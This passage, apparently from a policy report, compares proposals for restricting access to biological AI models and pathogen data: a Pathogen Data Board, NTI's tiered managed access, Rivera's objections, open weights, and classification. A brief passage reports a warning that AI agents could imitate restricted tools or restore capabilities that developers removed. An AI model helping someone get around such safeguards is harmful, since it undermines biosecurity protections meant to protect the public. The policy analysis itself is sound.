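The Department of Energy may already have a starting point in its Scalable Protected Data system, which meets federal security standards and which Pannu suggests as a template. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants Congress to fund a pilot at the national laboratories, perhaps led by Berkeley. Each agency would keep its own data, but researchers would apply once and search everything through one interface. A national commission recommended a similar "Web of Biological Data" in 2025, but Judd notes that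 no law had created it by May 2026.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Under the plan from Bloomfield and colleagues, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough for scientists to apply on their own, naming the virus families, the properties and the amounts of data that belong at each level. The lead scientist would choose a level before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the choice within a guaranteed time. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal decisions to an independent body.

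Much of this design responds to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that an agency can be objective about the risks of research it funds. The same doubt applies to the Department of Energy and its laboratories.

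The board's rules would bind every scientist, including those who take no government money. Many existing biosafety policies cover only institutions with federal grants, but companies also do significant work on pathogens and biological models. If the rules bound only national laboratories and grantees, a privately funded company could repeat Livermore's measurements and post them, and Livermore's precautions would achieve very little.

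This is a strong argument, but acting on it would make the proposal much harder to enact. Binding private scientists would take an act of Congress, and a rule against publishing their own measurements could face a First Amendment challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first rules if Congress is slow, but those rules would not cover private scientists for now. They also accept that the system can work in the long run only if other countries with major biology laboratories adopt similar rules.

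They describe the levels as preliminary and would revise them if models turned out to learn enough from sequences alone. All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax would be level 0. This gap may matter to a biodefense laboratory.

An outbreak would severely test the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that officials would have had to decide very early whether to lift them. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and companies were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The genome alone would probably have been level 1, but studies of how the virus enters cells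 could have been level 3 or 4.

The exception requested in the post would not wait for a committee. The restrictions could be lifted automatically when a health agency reports that a virus is spreading between people, and the board could restore them later. A mistake would mean that restrictions had been lifted on some sensitive data about a virus that turned out not to spread far.

### NTI's managed access to finished models

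*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, sorts finished models rather than data into four risk levels. It treats downloading a model differently from using it on the developer's computers. Users of a hosted model send in questions and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place.

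| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene therapy viruses that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
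| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new measurements | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

The checks start with the applicant's email address and affiliation. At level 4, someone might also look at grant documents or call a colleague. A model moves up the scale if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

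Level 2 could matter most to the energy department's science laboratories. The microbe models that Berkeley and its partners are planning might well belong in this level. Berkeley could let anyone run such a model online, but would have to verify people's identities before letting them download the weights. That is stricter than the open release planned under the Genesis Open Models Initiative.

Some laboratories already restrict access to some of their models. Carter and Butchello describe two unnamed national laboratories. The first has published some of its biodefense tools but shares its generative design systems only with vetted collaborators. Outsiders must be on site and supervised to use the systems connected to experiments. The laboratory consulted biosecurity experts about the risks but had no established method for judging them. The project's funders generally decide who needs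 vetting.

The second laboratory has a detailed simulation of how epidemics would spread in the United States. Its staff run scenarios for federal agencies and brief them on the results, so the agencies never receive the model. The government sponsor told the laboratory to restrict access, and the team believes that deciding whether to do so would otherwise have been much harder. The restriction has made publishing difficult because few journals accept results from a closed model.

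Both laboratories had the staff and computers to control access, but they may find it harder to get outsiders' trust. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed expected foreign scientists to have difficulty joining a platform run by the US government. One worried that American scientists would hesitate to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts. Checks on affiliation can also favour famous universities over new or poorer institutions.

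*Position: Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity*, a 2025 workshop paper, goes further than NTI on high-risk models. It argues that only trusted researchers and institutions with suitable biosecurity capacity should receive them, while lower-risk work stays open. Its central premise is that only a small community legitimately needs such specialised tools. That may be true of a model built to design viruses, but it is doubtful for general protein models, whose uses range from medicines to laundry enzymes.

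### Objections from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological models. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium published both this paper and Judd's proposal for managed access to data.

Rivera mainly objects that nobody has properly described the threat. A threat model would set out who might misuse a tool, what they would use it for, and which step the tool would make easier. Without one, a developer can't tell which models to restrict or whom to refuse. Carter and Butchello have made some progress by listing misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, based on a detailed rubric published in September 2025, but they acknowledge that no accepted way to assign risk levels exists yet. The objection is therefore weakest for a model trained on new measurements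 of dangerous viruses and strongest for the general models at level 2.

Computing power is not a reliable guide to which models should be restricted. Rivera compares two well-known protein models with President Biden's former reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, used 1.38 × 10^23 operations and would have exceeded the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs entirely new proteins, used 2.14 × 10^20, about 645 times less than AlphaFold 3, and would have fallen below it, although Rivera considers protein design potentially more hazardous than structure prediction. Testing what a model can do would be better, if researchers can make the tests reliable.

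Cost is another obstacle, because university groups build many of these models and few can afford to host them for outside users or vet those users. This is a good reason not to impose NTI's checks on every academic group without funding, but it doesn't apply to the national laboratories. Rivera recommends that the laboratories expand their computing facilities and host future high-risk models for others, under tiered access. Carter and Butchello also want funders to provide cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly.

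Rivera also argues that restrictions make a model less useful. Scientists often need the weights to fine-tune a model for their own problem, and the code to combine it with other tools. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers complained that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code, and feared that others would waste time rebuilding it. Some hosted systems allow fine-tuning, and developers can give reviewers special access. Google DeepMind has since let academic users download AlphaFold 3's weights. These measures help with known requests but are less useful to someone who wants to take a model apart and try an unusual idea.

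### The case for open-weight science models

Supporters of open weights value them for these reasons, and because outsiders can look for errors and dangers that the developer missed. Rivera also pointed to precedent in 2025, when Meta, DeepSeek and other developers of general language models were releasing their weights.

The precedent looks weaker now, at least for biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and other research biology capabilities from general users of its most capable model. These companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights private anyway, so their example is a poor guide to what a publicly funded laboratory should do.

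Bloomfield and colleagues make a better argument for openness. An attacker who wants to fine-tune a harmless open model for misuse needs suitable data, so developers have less reason to worry about releasing the model if the most dangerous measurements are controlled. A laboratory could then publish a general DNA model and keep only the pathogen measurements closed. This would protect less if public sequences are enough for the fine-tuning.

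More capable AI agents could weaken all these controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general AI systems may increasingly be able to imitate parts of a restricted tool using published papers and open software. They might also help someone restore abilities a developer had removed. Unpublished measurements should be harder to reproduce than code. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes a strategy of nine overlapping measures, on the grounds that an attacker could get around any one of them.

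### How the proposals differ from classification

| Approach | Who decides | On what evidence | What a scientist can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Authorised government official | Damage to national security that the official can describe | Challenge it if cleared for access; otherwise request a declassification review |
| Johns Hopkins advice | Department of Energy | Review before building, then tests against fixed thresholds | No specific appeal |
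| Biosecurity Data Levels | Lead scientist, checked by a committee or the board | Type and amount of pathogen data | Appeal to an independent body |
| NTI framework | Developer or hosting platform | Misuse scenarios and risk factors | No specific appeal |
| Rivera's approach | Federal agencies, with outside experts | Threat models and tests of ability | No specific appeal |

The restricted-release paper considers both government regulation and self-governance by researchers, so a rejected applicant's options would depend on whether the government or researchers ran the system.

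The approaches would also lead to different restrictions on the same laboratory model. The soil model trained on public genomes would be unrestricted under the data levels, even after testers found that it could predict drug resistance in bacteria found in humans. NTI's framework could cover the model because the framework's misuse scenarios include identifying features that alter resistance. An official could consider classifying the model, but might be too uncertain about the damage to do so.

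Livermore's antibody model would face some control under most of the proposals if the virus could cause a pandemic. Under the Johns Hopkins advice, the measurements would count as sensitive because they show how the virus evades a drug. Under the data levels, new measurements would stay in a trusted research environment. NTI would probably put the model at level 3 or 4. Vetted vaccine developers could use the model under any of these proposals, but most of them could not if an official classified it as Secret.

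Classification is the only protection that clearly suits the model trained on intelligence analysts' secret scores. That model might be no help in making a pathogen, but it reveals what the United States knows about foreign weapons programmes, so a platform that checked users' university affiliations would be the wrong way to protect it.

The Department of Energy could adopt much of this for its own models without waiting for Congress. It could use the laboratories' contracts to require a review before training, set thresholds and offer hosted access. It could not give outside scientists an appeal to a body as independent as the proposed board, and it might struggle to refuse a freedom of information request for weights that were neither classified nor otherwise exempt.
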